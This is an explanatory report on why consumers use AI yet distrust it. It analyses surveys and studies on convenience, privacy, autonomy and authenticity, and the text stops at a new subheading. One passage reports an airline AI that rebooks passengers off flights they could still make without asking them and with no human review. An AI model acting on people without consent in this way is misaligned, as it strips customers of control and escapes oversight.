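# Why consumers use AI and distrust it: evidence on convenience, privacy, autonomy and authenticity

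## What the paradox claims

The AI paradox is that many consumers want artificial intelligence because it saves them time and effort, while many also object to what it does to their privacy, their control over decisions, and the authenticity of what they buy, read and watch. Researchers, pollsters and journalists do not always mean the same thing by "paradox", and each meaning calls for different evidence.

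Suppose an airline cancels a woman's evening flight. She tells an AI agent, a program that can act on websites as well as answer questions, to book her the next seat home for under 200 euros and to let her hotel know. While she waits, she writes in the journal she keeps for her therapist. The journal app offers to rewrite the entry more clearly, and she declines, even though she has just let another program spend her money.

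The woman is invented, but both halves of the example have real counterparts. Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026) quotes a manager at Sabre, an airline software supplier, who expects passengers to notice AI in customer service during 2027, especially when flights are cancelled. United, however, has banned AI agents from booking on customers' behalf, as Stoltz reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents to Find Cheaper Flights* (2026). The nearest parallel to the journal is an episode from the journalist John Seabrook, retold by Puntoni, Reczek and colleagues in *Consumers and Artificial Intelligence*. Seabrook was writing an email to his son and had typed "I am p", intending to write "pleased". Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a sentence, offered "proud of you", and he accepted. Afterwards he wondered whether the computer had become his co-writer. He wrote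 that he would gladly let Google find the fastest route from Brooklyn to Boston, but he feared where letting it finish his sentences would lead.

### Convenience and the three objections

Convenience is the time and effort a product saves its user. With AI, much of the effort saved is in choosing. André, Carmon and colleagues (2017) point out in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that recommendation algorithms spare shoppers both the search for products and the unpleasant trade-offs between them.

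INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes privacy as deciding which behaviours and preferences to share and which to keep private, and concludes that people who lose privacy also lose some autonomy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* argues that a company threatens people's autonomy when it uses what it knows about them to influence their decisions. Someone who tells a pollster that they worry about AI and privacy may therefore object to a company watching them or to it influencing their decisions.

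Consumer autonomy is a person's sense of making their own choices and controlling the outcome. Han and Ko (2025), in *Consumer Autonomy in Generative AI Services*, separate the freedom to choose from confidence in one's influence over the result. Someone who picks her own lottery numbers, for example, chooses freely but has no control over the draw. Other definitions treat autonomy as an ability rather than a feeling. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* quotes Wertenbroch and colleagues, who define it as the ability to make and carry out decisions without outside influence from other agents. A questionnaire about autonomy measures only the feeling, which a shopper can have without the ability, for example when a ranking algorithm has already hidden the options she would have preferred.

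Perceived authenticity is the judgement that a message or product is what it appears to be and comes from a real person, feeling or tradition. Seabrook may well have been proud of his son, so everything in his email could have been true, but he doubted whether the sentence came from him.

All three objections apply to the therapy journal, so it isn't clear which of them led the woman to refuse. Changing the app one feature at a time might make it clear. If she accepts the rewrite once the program runs only on her own phone, her objection was privacy. If she accepts it once she can reject each change, it was autonomy. If she still refuses and allows only a spelling check, authenticity is the most likely explanation.

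### Consumer autonomy and system autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean a property of the machine. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Each of their five levels describes the role left to the user. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time, while a consultant gives preferences and feedback to an agent that leads. An approver signs off on particular steps, and an observer only watches. The woman with the cancelled flight set a price limit and then became something close to an observer.

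It is tempting to treat the two kinds of autonomy as a fixed sum, so that whatever the system gains the consumer loses. *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents* comes near to this view, with the argument that high decision autonomy in an algorithm can deprive consumers of their own. Two services at one airline suggest a looser relation. In a feature that American Airlines (2026) announced for its app, eligible members of the loyalty programme select the kind of seat they want, and the app moves them automatically when a matching one becomes free. The airline's rebooking system also moves passengers automatically, but without asking them. Gatemand (2026), in *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking*, reported that it was taking people off flights they could still make, with no human checking its work. The system had been running for three years before complaints about it became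 well known, according to Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*

System autonomy is high in both services, but only the seat feature starts with an instruction from the customer. Writers on AI ethics hold that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and which to hand over, a principle that *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* calls a decide-to-delegate model. Delegation, meaning letting an AI carry out a task or make a decision on one's behalf, can then be an exercise of consumer autonomy. The woman exercises hers when she sends the agent to rebook, and again when she turns down the rewrite.

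### Four situations that share the name

Ambivalence fits the word "paradox" best. An ambivalent person evaluates the same thing both positively and negatively at the same time. For example, she finds her voice assistant both useful and creepy. To detect this, a researcher needs two ratings from each person, one of the product's good side and one of its bad side. A single scale from bad to good is not enough, because a person with two strong feelings and a person with none may both mark the middle.

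Averages can make a population look ambivalent when nobody in it is. This would happen if half the people loved voice assistants and the other half distrusted them. Researchers can check for this by looking at individual answers. If there are two camps, the people who rate the benefits high will rate the dangers low, and few will rate both high.

Task dependence means that a person welcomes AI for one task and rejects it for another, as the woman with the journal does. The two attitudes are consistent because they concern different tasks. A study of task dependence has to ask the same people about several tasks. The tasks should also differ in known ways, such as how serious an error would be or how personal the result is. Otherwise the study can show that people accept AI for some tasks and reject it for others, but not where they draw the line or why.

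An attitude–behaviour gap exists when people say one thing about a product and do another with it. Evidence of a gap has to compare what the same person said and did about the same product. A poll showing that most adults worry about AI does not establish a gap, even if sales are rising, because the worriers and the buyers may be different people. Even a real gap can have an ordinary explanation, such as when someone dislikes a company's chatbot but uses it because the company has closed its telephone line.

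Several of these can hold at once, and published percentages rarely separate them, but simple arithmetic sometimes helps. Realtid reports a Booking.com survey of just over 37,000 people in which 89% wanted to use AI when planning future trips and 12% were comfortable with AI making decisions on its own. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 77% (89 minus 12) wanted AI's help but were not comfortable with it deciding alone, so the respondents cannot simply be divided into enthusiasts and sceptics. But planning with AI and letting it decide alone are different tasks, so the figures suggest that attitudes depend on the task and do not show whether anyone is torn about a single product.

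The same calculation is less informative for a smaller survey of 3,250 travellers, which Realtid also reports. In that survey, 63% wanted AI to watch hotel prices and 44% were comfortable with it planning their itinerary. Between 19% and 56% therefore accept price watching but not itinerary planning, and finding the exact share would require the individual answers.

### Where the idea comes from

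Marketing researchers had a theory of such conflicts long before consumer AI. For *Paradoxes of Technology* (1998), David Mick and Susan Fournier interviewed people at length about the devices in their homes and described eight paradoxes. For example, a device that gives its owner freedom also makes the owner dependent on it, and one that saves time on some tasks uses it up on others. These paradoxes fit the ambivalence reading because the same person experiences both sides in the same product. Mick and Fournier also described how people cope, from putting off a purchase to mastering the device.

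In the 2000s, researchers studying internet use gave the name "privacy paradox" to a gap between attitudes and behaviour. People who said they cared about their personal data gave it away for small rewards. One explanation is an older theory, the privacy calculus, in which people disclose data when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks.

André and colleagues brought the discussion to AI in what they call a speculative review. Their "potential paradox" is that technology which makes choosing easier can backfire if it undermines people's sense of autonomy. The likely result is reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has restricted. Their wording shows how easily disagreement between people can be confused with mixed feelings within one person. They write that consumers seem ambivalent about self-driving cars, but then describe two groups who may not be ambivalent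 at all, many who look to the gains in efficiency and others who are reluctant to give up driving.

Their evidence that autonomy is a separate motive is more precise. In an experiment by Schrift and colleagues, participants who believed that a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences chose options they liked less. Those who believed that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences stayed with their favourites. The prediction group gave up some enjoyment, apparently to avoid being predictable.

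The same review includes evidence that people sometimes want less autonomy. Botti and colleagues interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died in intensive care. In France doctors decide whether to withdraw life support, while in the United States parents make the final decision. The French parents reported less distress and coped better with their grief, though some wished they had been more involved. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the burden of deciding caused the difference, but it does count against the simple rule that more consumer autonomy is better.

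André and colleagues also leave open what gives people the feeling of autonomy. People may have it whenever their own thoughts seem to cause what happens, or only when they settle an inner conflict, such as one between a selfish and an unselfish wish. A maker of self-driving cars should let riders take the wheel or set the driving style if the first account is right. If the second is right, it might do better to present giving up the wheel as a moral choice that makes roads safer. Nobody had tested the two accounts against each other when the review appeared.

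The review speculates that people will not let an algorithm make choices that bear on their identity, such as whom to date, which charity to support or which church to join. A therapy journal would also fit on that list.

### Four experiences and their costs

Puntoni and colleagues start from what AI does with consumers and ask how consumers experience it. They identify four experiences, each with a benefit and a corresponding drawback.

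| Experience | What happens | Benefit: the consumer feels | Cost: the consumer feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data capture | An AI collects the consumer's data, with or without a deliberate act of sharing | served | exploited |
| Classification | The consumer gets personalised predictions and takes them as a sign of what type of person the AI sees | understood | misunderstood |
| Delegation | An AI does a task that the consumer would otherwise have done | empowered | replaced |
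| Social | The consumer communicates with an AI, such as a voice assistant or a service chatbot | connected | alienated |

Data capture gives consumers customised services, often for free. In their account, the harm comes mainly from a loss of personal control, because people do not understand how companies collect and combine their data. One of their cases is Danielle, an American who had installed Amazon's Echo speakers throughout her home. One speaker recorded a private conversation and sent it to a number in her address book. She said she would never plug the device in again.

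A good prediction can flatter consumers by classifying them in a group they want to belong to, while a bad one can irritate or harm them. A Spotify listener who had played a few covers of anime songs complained that his weekly recommendations contained little else and that he had no way to correct them. The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson protested that Apple's credit card gave him 20 times his wife's limit, although the couple filed joint tax returns.

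Delegation frees people's time for things they enjoy more or do better. Puntoni and colleagues give three reasons why it can also threaten people: they like to credit results to their own skill, they stop practising what they hand over, and they lose some confidence in their abilities. Anglers, for example, now have GPS, sonar and lures with reflections invisible to humans, and the biologist Culum Brown suggested that this technology leaves them little reason to catch the fish themselves.

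Social experiences are most useful when the alternative is no contact with the company. They fail when the AI misses what any person would notice. One chatbot asked a user how he would describe a bot to his grandmother. When he replied that she was dead, it thanked him for the feedback and added a thumbs-up.

Rebooking the flight and rewriting the journal are both delegation, so delegation alone does not explain why the woman treats them differently. Puntoni and colleagues suggest distinguishing tasks that people do for the result from tasks that reflect who they are. Most people are happy to let a thermostat program itself, but someone whose identity is tied to housekeeping may resent it. They raise this as a question for research.

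The framework has two weaknesses as an account of the paradox. First, privacy fits under data capture and consumer autonomy mostly under delegation, but authenticity has no category of its own. It appears in the angler's sense of cheating and in a remark that consumers' renewed interest in authentic experiences may be a sign of alienation. Second, the cases are anecdotes, and most describe only the downside of using AI. Danielle trusted her speakers and later stopped, so her case shows a change of mind rather than ambivalence. The article gives researchers a list of feelings to measure but reports no measurements.

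### Measuring the size of a response

Experiments use different rating scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the mean. For a comparison of AI with a human,

d = (mean rating of AI − mean rating of human) / SD

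where SD combines the spread of the two groups. For groups of equal size it is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. A negative d means that people rated AI below the human. This is AI aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called algorithm aversion in their experiments of 2015. A positive d means AI appreciation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

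The formula works for any two groups. Han and Ko had South Korean adults use a generative AI tool to summarise national policies, and let only some of them choose between the tool's answers or ask for changes. On a hard version of the task, people with this choice rated their autonomy at 5.38 on average on a seven-point scale, and people without it at 4.96. The standard deviations were 0.78 and 0.73, which combine to about 0.76 if the groups were of equal size. Dividing the 0.42 difference in means by this gives a d of about 0.56. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with a choice would report more autonomy than a random person from the other group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On an easy version of the task, the means were 5.34 and 5.20, d was about 0.18, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

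Because d is an average, it can hide the opposing groups that the averaging reading describes. If AI raises ratings by half a standard deviation for half the participants and lowers them by the same amount for the other half, the overall d is zero.

The results also depend a lot on whether each participant sees both options or only one. In Han and Ko's experiment, each person saw only one version. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so the difference between them shows the effect of the choice of answers. When a researcher shows the same person an AI's poem beside a human's, the contrast draws attention to who wrote what, and she may answer from a general belief about which ought to be better. A reader who sees one poem has to judge it more or less on its own, which is how people usually encounter an advertisement or a song. Shoppers deciding between a human adviser and a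 robot are closer to participants who see both options.

The size of d also depends on the study design. When the same people rate both options, some researchers divide the average difference by the spread of each person's difference between the two ratings. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, that spread is only about 0.63 times the spread of the ratings themselves, so a d of 0.30 becomes 0.47 even though the ratings are the same.

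Showing each participant both options gives a difference score for each person, which is needed to test both task dependence and the averaging reading. When each participant sees only one option, a small average dislike of AI looks the same whether everyone dislikes it slightly or a minority dislikes it strongly.

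## Opinion polls on using and trusting AI

Opinion polls show how many people use AI and how many distrust it. The AI paradox, however, concerns people who do both, and few polls publish how many there are. Sometimes a minimum can be calculated from the published totals, and a handful of polls give enough detail for an estimate.

### What two totals imply

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of a random sample of 1,397 American adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March. Interviewers asked whether people had used AI tools for any of eight activities, including research, writing and medical advice. Research was the most common, at 51%. Although "never" was not on the list, 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools, leaving 73% who did not say this. Interviewers also asked how much of the time people think they can trust information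 generated by AI, and 49% answered "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever", so 76% had low trust.

Now imagine 100 adults who answer in these proportions. The 73 users and the 76 people with low trust add up to 149, so at least 49 people must belong to both groups. As a formula,

overlap ≥ A + B − 100

where A and B are the two percentages. The overlap also cannot be larger than the smaller group, so the true figure lies somewhere between 49% and 73% of adults. Its place in that range depends on how the individual answers pair up, and two totals contain no information about that.

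The 49% is probably a little too high because it counts as users the 4% who gave no answer about their activities. Without them, users are 69% of adults and the minimum drops to 45%. Each total also has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the minimum could be a few points higher or lower.

What people mean by "only some of the time" matters more. Someone who trusts a chatbot with recipes but checks what it tells her about tax could well choose that answer, and that would be sensible caution. If only "hardly ever" counts as distrust, the minimum share of people who both use AI and distrust it falls to 73 + 27 − 100 = 0. The totals are compatible with no user distrusting AI, because the 27% who hardly ever trust it could be the same 27% who have never used it. Results by generation narrowly rule this out. Among people born between 1997 and 2008, 16% had never used AI and 25% hardly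 ever trust it, so at least 9% of this group (84 + 25 − 100) use it and hardly ever trust it.

Two computer scientists at Quinnipiac interpreted nearly identical trust figures differently. In a release by Quinnipiac University (2025), Brian O'Neill called it reassuring that so many people trusted AI only sometimes or hardly ever. A year later, his colleague Chetan Jaiswal called the contradiction between people's use of AI and their trust in it "striking".

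Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern in separate questions, which is necessary for measuring ambivalence. In 2026, 35% of adults were at least somewhat excited about AI and 80% were at least somewhat concerned. Between 15% and 35% of adults were therefore both, so more than four in ten of the excited adults were also concerned.

### Polls that show the overlap

A cross-tabulation splits the answers to one question by the answers to another, and it can replace the minimum with an estimate. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, contains one. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 American adults how often they use AI in their personal lives and how much they trust the information it provides.

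| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | Not much or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 20% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 26% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 47% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 80% |

Roughly 20% of adults use AI but have little or no trust in the information it provides. This total combines daily users with low trust (about 4% of all adults), weekly users (4%) and occasional users (12%), each calculated by multiplying the group's size by the proportion of its members with low trust. The total is approximate because the published percentages for occasional users add up to 103%.

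If 62% of people use AI and 50% have little or no trust in its information, at least 12% must do both. If use and trust were unrelated, the overlap would be 31% (50% of 62%). The actual figure is between the two because most people who distrust AI's information don't use AI. About one in three users has little or no trust in it, so on this measure the paradox describes a minority.

Familiarity with AI may build confidence in it, as NORC suggests, but people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and a poll taken at one moment cannot separate the two. If familiarity does build confidence, it is probably not because users learn how AI works. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports results from a July 2026 National AI Opinion Monitor survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily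 users got 49% right, against 48% for all respondents, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics.

The market research company Ipsos found a much larger share of distrustful users in *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*. Two in three American users said they do not trust AI tools but use them anyway. On a separate question in the same survey, however, most people familiar with AI trusted it to be accurate, consistent and unbiased, and 89% trusted it to be fast. They trusted it least on privacy. The most likely explanation is that many users who said they don't trust AI tools were thinking of their data, or meant that they check the output. Only 29% said they trust AI's work and therefore don't check it.

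Concern about privacy, unlike concern about accuracy, varies little with how much people use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 about AI's effects over the next ten years. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% of heavy users, 69% of light users and 68% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security. The three groups differed widely on AI's overall effect on the country, which 29% of heavy users, 40% of light users and 54% of non-users expected to be negative.

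Since 79% of the sample had used or interacted with AI in the past month, about 55% of all adults had both used it and expected it to harm privacy. General worry about AI also seems to have little to do with use. The Rutgers researchers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

The usual objection to reading a paradox into poll totals is that the people who worry about AI may not be the people who use it. This objection holds up fairly well for distrust of AI's answers but poorly for privacy. If privacy worries are equally common among users and non-users, something else must decide who uses AI, possibly whether people see any use for it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who never use chatbots for their reasons, six in ten named lack of interest as a major one, and privacy and accuracy came next. Polls that list other options get different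 answers. In Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, 37% of non-users gave distrust as their reason.

### Use has risen faster than trust

Every long-running poll shows more people using AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. The Rutgers project found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool by July 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. In NORC's polls, the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, and about two thirds of that drop had happened by late August.

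Annenberg's two 2026 polls are an exception. The share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in the spring to 21% in the summer, even though most respondents took part in both polls. This rise is hard to interpret because a five-point change is only just larger than chance would explain, and what people remember of the past month may vary with the season or with how they understand the phrase "interact with".

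Trust in AI has hardly changed. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% in April 2025. Over the same year, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. The change in overall use is less certain because Quinnipiac altered its list of activities and the share giving no answer fell from 11% to 4%. Overall use rose by 2 to 17 points, depending on how one counts the people who gave no answer. The Rutgers project likewise found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest held steady at 46%, although it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

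Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 adults took part.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | Have used or use ChatGPT |
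|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, when fewer than one adult in five had tried it. Wording does not explain the increase, because the question was the same in 2022 and 2023, although the 2021 survey had asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and given examples (questionnaire in Pew Research Center, 2026). Since then, the share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled while concern has stayed within two points, so experience with chatbots has not reassured people on balance.

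Gallup's polling with Bentley University shows more change over these years than Pew's flat line. It asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose by 10 points to 31% between 2023 and 2025 (Gallup, 2025), then fell to 27% in 2026. People's judgement of what AI does may change more readily than their feelings about it, but this is a guess, because Pew and Gallup use different questions and samples.

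### AI that people use and AI that others use on them

Most chatbot users say that chatbots help their productivity. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said this and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. Half of adults don't use chatbots, so these figures amount to about six in ten users and one in ten users. Adults were also more likely to say that chatbots help their creativity than hurt it, but by a much smaller margin (21% to 11%).

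Attitudes change when someone else operates the AI. The Rutgers survey covered five decisions: whom to hire, who gets a loan, who gets into college, who gets parole, and who gets medical treatment first. For each one, fewer than one in ten people would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision, and 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. Quinnipiac found that 80% of adults would be unwilling to take a job where an AI program supervised them directly, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule.

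In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of white-collar workers said they use AI to help them do their jobs, and 88% said they would refuse an AI supervisor. At least 37% of white-collar workers (49 + 88 − 100), or three quarters of those who use AI at work, must therefore be in both groups. The poll included only about 300 white-collar workers, so each percentage could be off by around seven points, but even then most of those who use AI at work would refuse an AI supervisor.

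These people's views are consistent. A worker can ignore a draft from a chatbot but has to follow a schedule set by an AI supervisor, so using the chatbot leaves the worker's autonomy largely intact. The stakes also differ. People mostly use chatbots to look things up, while parole boards decide whether someone stays in prison. People could dislike AI in parole decisions because an error would be so serious, not because of who is in charge.

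In the Rutgers survey, 34% of respondents would allow AI to assist with hiring without making the final call, while fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised. The stakes are the same in both cases and only the AI's autonomy differs, so the 34% evidently care about who decides.

In another question, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. O'Neill took this as a sign of distrust. Wanting both could also be sensible, since a second reader may catch what the first one misses, and Quinnipiac didn't specify whether the two together would be more accurate than the AI alone.

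Polls are also unfavourable to AI in advertising, where the company operates the AI but little is at stake for the customer. Gartner's *Marketing Survey Finds 50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI* (2026) reports that half of American consumers would prefer to give their business to brands that do not use generative AI in messages, advertising and other consumer content. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% viewed AI-made advertisements negatively, 19% viewed them positively and 32% were neutral. Gartner's release does not state how many people had no preference. Neither poll shows whether people avoid such advertisements, and click rates may suggest a different pattern.

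High stakes therefore cannot fully explain why people dislike AI when others use it. In advertising, concern about authenticity probably plays a part. Gartner reports that 68% of consumers frequently wonder whether the content they see is real. People may also doubt a company's motives, since only 27% in Gallup's survey trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Separating these explanations would require an experiment.

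*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, also found a desire for control. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and nearly three quarters would let AI assist them at least a little with everyday tasks, so at least a third must want more control and also be willing to accept its help. The results also fit the guess by André and colleagues that people will resist algorithms in choices that bear on their identity. Two thirds said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% said the same about advising people on their faith in God, whereas 74% accepted at least a small role for AI in weather forecasting.

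### Worry about oneself and worry about society

People expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. Asked about the effect on them personally, 31% expected a negative one and 23% a positive one.

The gap is widest on jobs. Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Among the youngest adults, the figures were 81% and 26%. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. The two beliefs are compatible, though workers' confidence about their own jobs may be wishful thinking. If AI eliminated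 one job in ten, most workers would still keep theirs.

Privacy may be different. In Pew's survey, 71% thought the increased use of AI would make their own personal information less secure, and only 3% thought it would become more secure. In Annenberg's survey, 69% expected harm to privacy and data security, but the question did not single out the respondent's own data. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that people consider themselves safer than others, perhaps because they think data collection affects every customer, while layoffs affect only some workers.

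The distinction matters for the paradox because people can use a tool for their own benefit and still worry about what it does to everyone else. Pew's 30% who find chatbots good for their productivity are describing an effect on themselves today, while the 40% who expect harm to society are forecasting the next 20 years. Many people could belong to both groups without being ambivalent, because "AI" can mean both a person's own chatbot and a whole industry.

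### Age and country

Young Americans use AI the most and have recently become about as wary of it as their elders. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 were also the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%, according to Pew. In 2021, 31% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, 12 points lower than the share among those aged 65 and over. By June 2026, that figure had risen to 55% and the gap had shrunk to four points. Among people over 30, most of the rise in concern had happened by 2023.

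Younger people seem less worried about the quality of AI's answers than about the companies using it and its consequences. In the Quinnipiac poll, 26% of the youngest generation trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of people born between 1946 and 1964. Yet in Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) puts their distrust at 79%, the highest of any age group.

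The pattern does not hold for NORC's trust question, where adults aged 30 to 44 were the least likely to have some or a lot of trust in AI's information (42%). Those aged 18 to 29 and 45 to 59 were the most likely, at 55% each.

Differences between countries are larger. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 80% of people in emerging economies intentionally use AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. Optimism follows a similar pattern. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the countries most excited about AI, and the most excited countries also tend to be those that expect AI to benefit their economies. On average across the 30 countries surveyed, 52% of people were excited about products and services that use AI, and 53% said that AI makes them nervous.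 The share who felt both could be as low as about 5%.

*Public Opinion*, a chapter in a yearly review by Stanford University's HAI institute, reports that optimism and nervousness about AI have both increased. Worldwide, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who say these products make them nervous rose to 52%. This is close to what the paradox would predict, although the people who became more optimistic may not be the ones who became more nervous.

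Some of the contrast between rich and poor countries may come from who answers the surveys. Where fewer people have internet access, online surveys tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. In the United States, Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* found that people with more education and income were more likely to use and trust AI. A sample with too many graduates would therefore make a country look keener on AI than it is.

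### Wording, samples and sponsors

Estimates of how many Americans use AI depend on how pollsters define use. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Estimates from other American polls range from 49% to 79%.

| Pollster and date | What counts as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Uses AI chatbots such as ChatGPT | 49% |
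| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Reads AI summaries in search results | 60% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Uses AI for personal activities | 62% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | Has used AI | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Has used AI tools for any of eight activities | 69–73% |
| Rutgers University, July 2026 | Has used at least one major AI tool | 72% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Used or interacted with AI in the past month | 79% |

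Two of these figures come from the same people in the same week. More of Pew's respondents read AI summaries than use chatbots, but some read the summaries only because search engines put them at the top of the page. Counting these readers as AI users raises the number of people who appear to use AI despite their misgivings.

The meaning of "trust" varies just as much. Quinnipiac asked how often AI's information can be trusted, NORC asked how much people trust it, and Gallup asked whether people trust businesses with the technology. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) uses the word to mean trusting an AI brand to do the right thing. A person could answer each question differently without contradicting herself.

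A middle option can alter a result even more. Quinnipiac offered a choice between more good and more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% chose harm. Gallup asked about AI in general and let people answer that the good and harm were equal. More than half chose that middle option, and 39% chose harm. Among people who took a side, 81% chose harm in Gallup's poll and 62% in Quinnipiac's. The same calculation for Pew gives 71% negative for society and 57% for oneself. The order of the three polls makes more sense with the middle removed, because the two questions about people's own lives got the less negative answers. This comparison assumes that people in the middle would divide in the same way as the rest.

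Pollsters also recruit respondents differently. Pew invites households at random from the postal service's address list, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection. Rutgers used a company that recruits people online and fills quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region. People who join online panels presumably spend more time on the internet than others, and may have tried more AI tools. The researchers weighted their data for internet use, which should correct some of this bias. The rise from 50% to 72% is more reliable than either figure alone if the bias was about the same in both years. Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample either, since only 3% of the people Pew originally approached answered its February survey, after refusals and dropouts at every stage.

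A small margin of error can be misleading. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) gives 2.5 points for 1,501 adults, the textbook value for a simple random sample before weighting. Annenberg gives 3.5 points for 1,320 adults, mostly because its margin accounts for the precision lost through weighting, which multiplies the textbook value of 2.7 by about 1.3. Neither margin covers errors from misleading questions or from people who never take part.

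Many polls also come from firms with something to sell. Gartner advises companies on marketing and technology, and its release about consumers' dislike of generative AI also promotes a report for marketing executives, two conferences and its own AI tool. The 50% figure may still be right, and Gallup's similar figure for advertisements supports it. But the release does not give the full question or make clear whether the 50% comes from the October 2025 survey of 1,539 consumers that it describes.

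*AI Use Is Up. AI Trust Is Down* (2026) claims in its headline that half of America uses a technology it doesn't trust. 5W, a communications firm that sells audits of how often chatbots cite a brand, assembled the study from separate surveys, including Pew's. If "half" refers to the 49% of adults who use chatbots in Pew's survey, the claim would be true only if nearly all of them distrusted AI. But in NORC's data, about two thirds of users had at least some trust in the information AI provides.

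Commercial interest can push towards optimism as well. Google commissioned the 21-country survey by Ipsos (2026), and the announcement stresses that AI use keeps growing and that people remain excited about many of its uses. The consultancy EY (2026) describes the public mood in Australia and New Zealand as "conditional acceptance", a description that would suit a firm whose clients want to know what those conditions are. With data like Stanford's, in which optimism and nervousness both rose, either kind of sponsor could write an accurate headline by reporting only one of the two.

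## Surveys that measure benefits and concerns in the same person

Researchers can use poll totals to work out the minimum number of people who see both benefits and dangers in a product. They can count those people directly if they ask each person about both, but they often collect the two answers without analysing them together.

### Two ratings from each person

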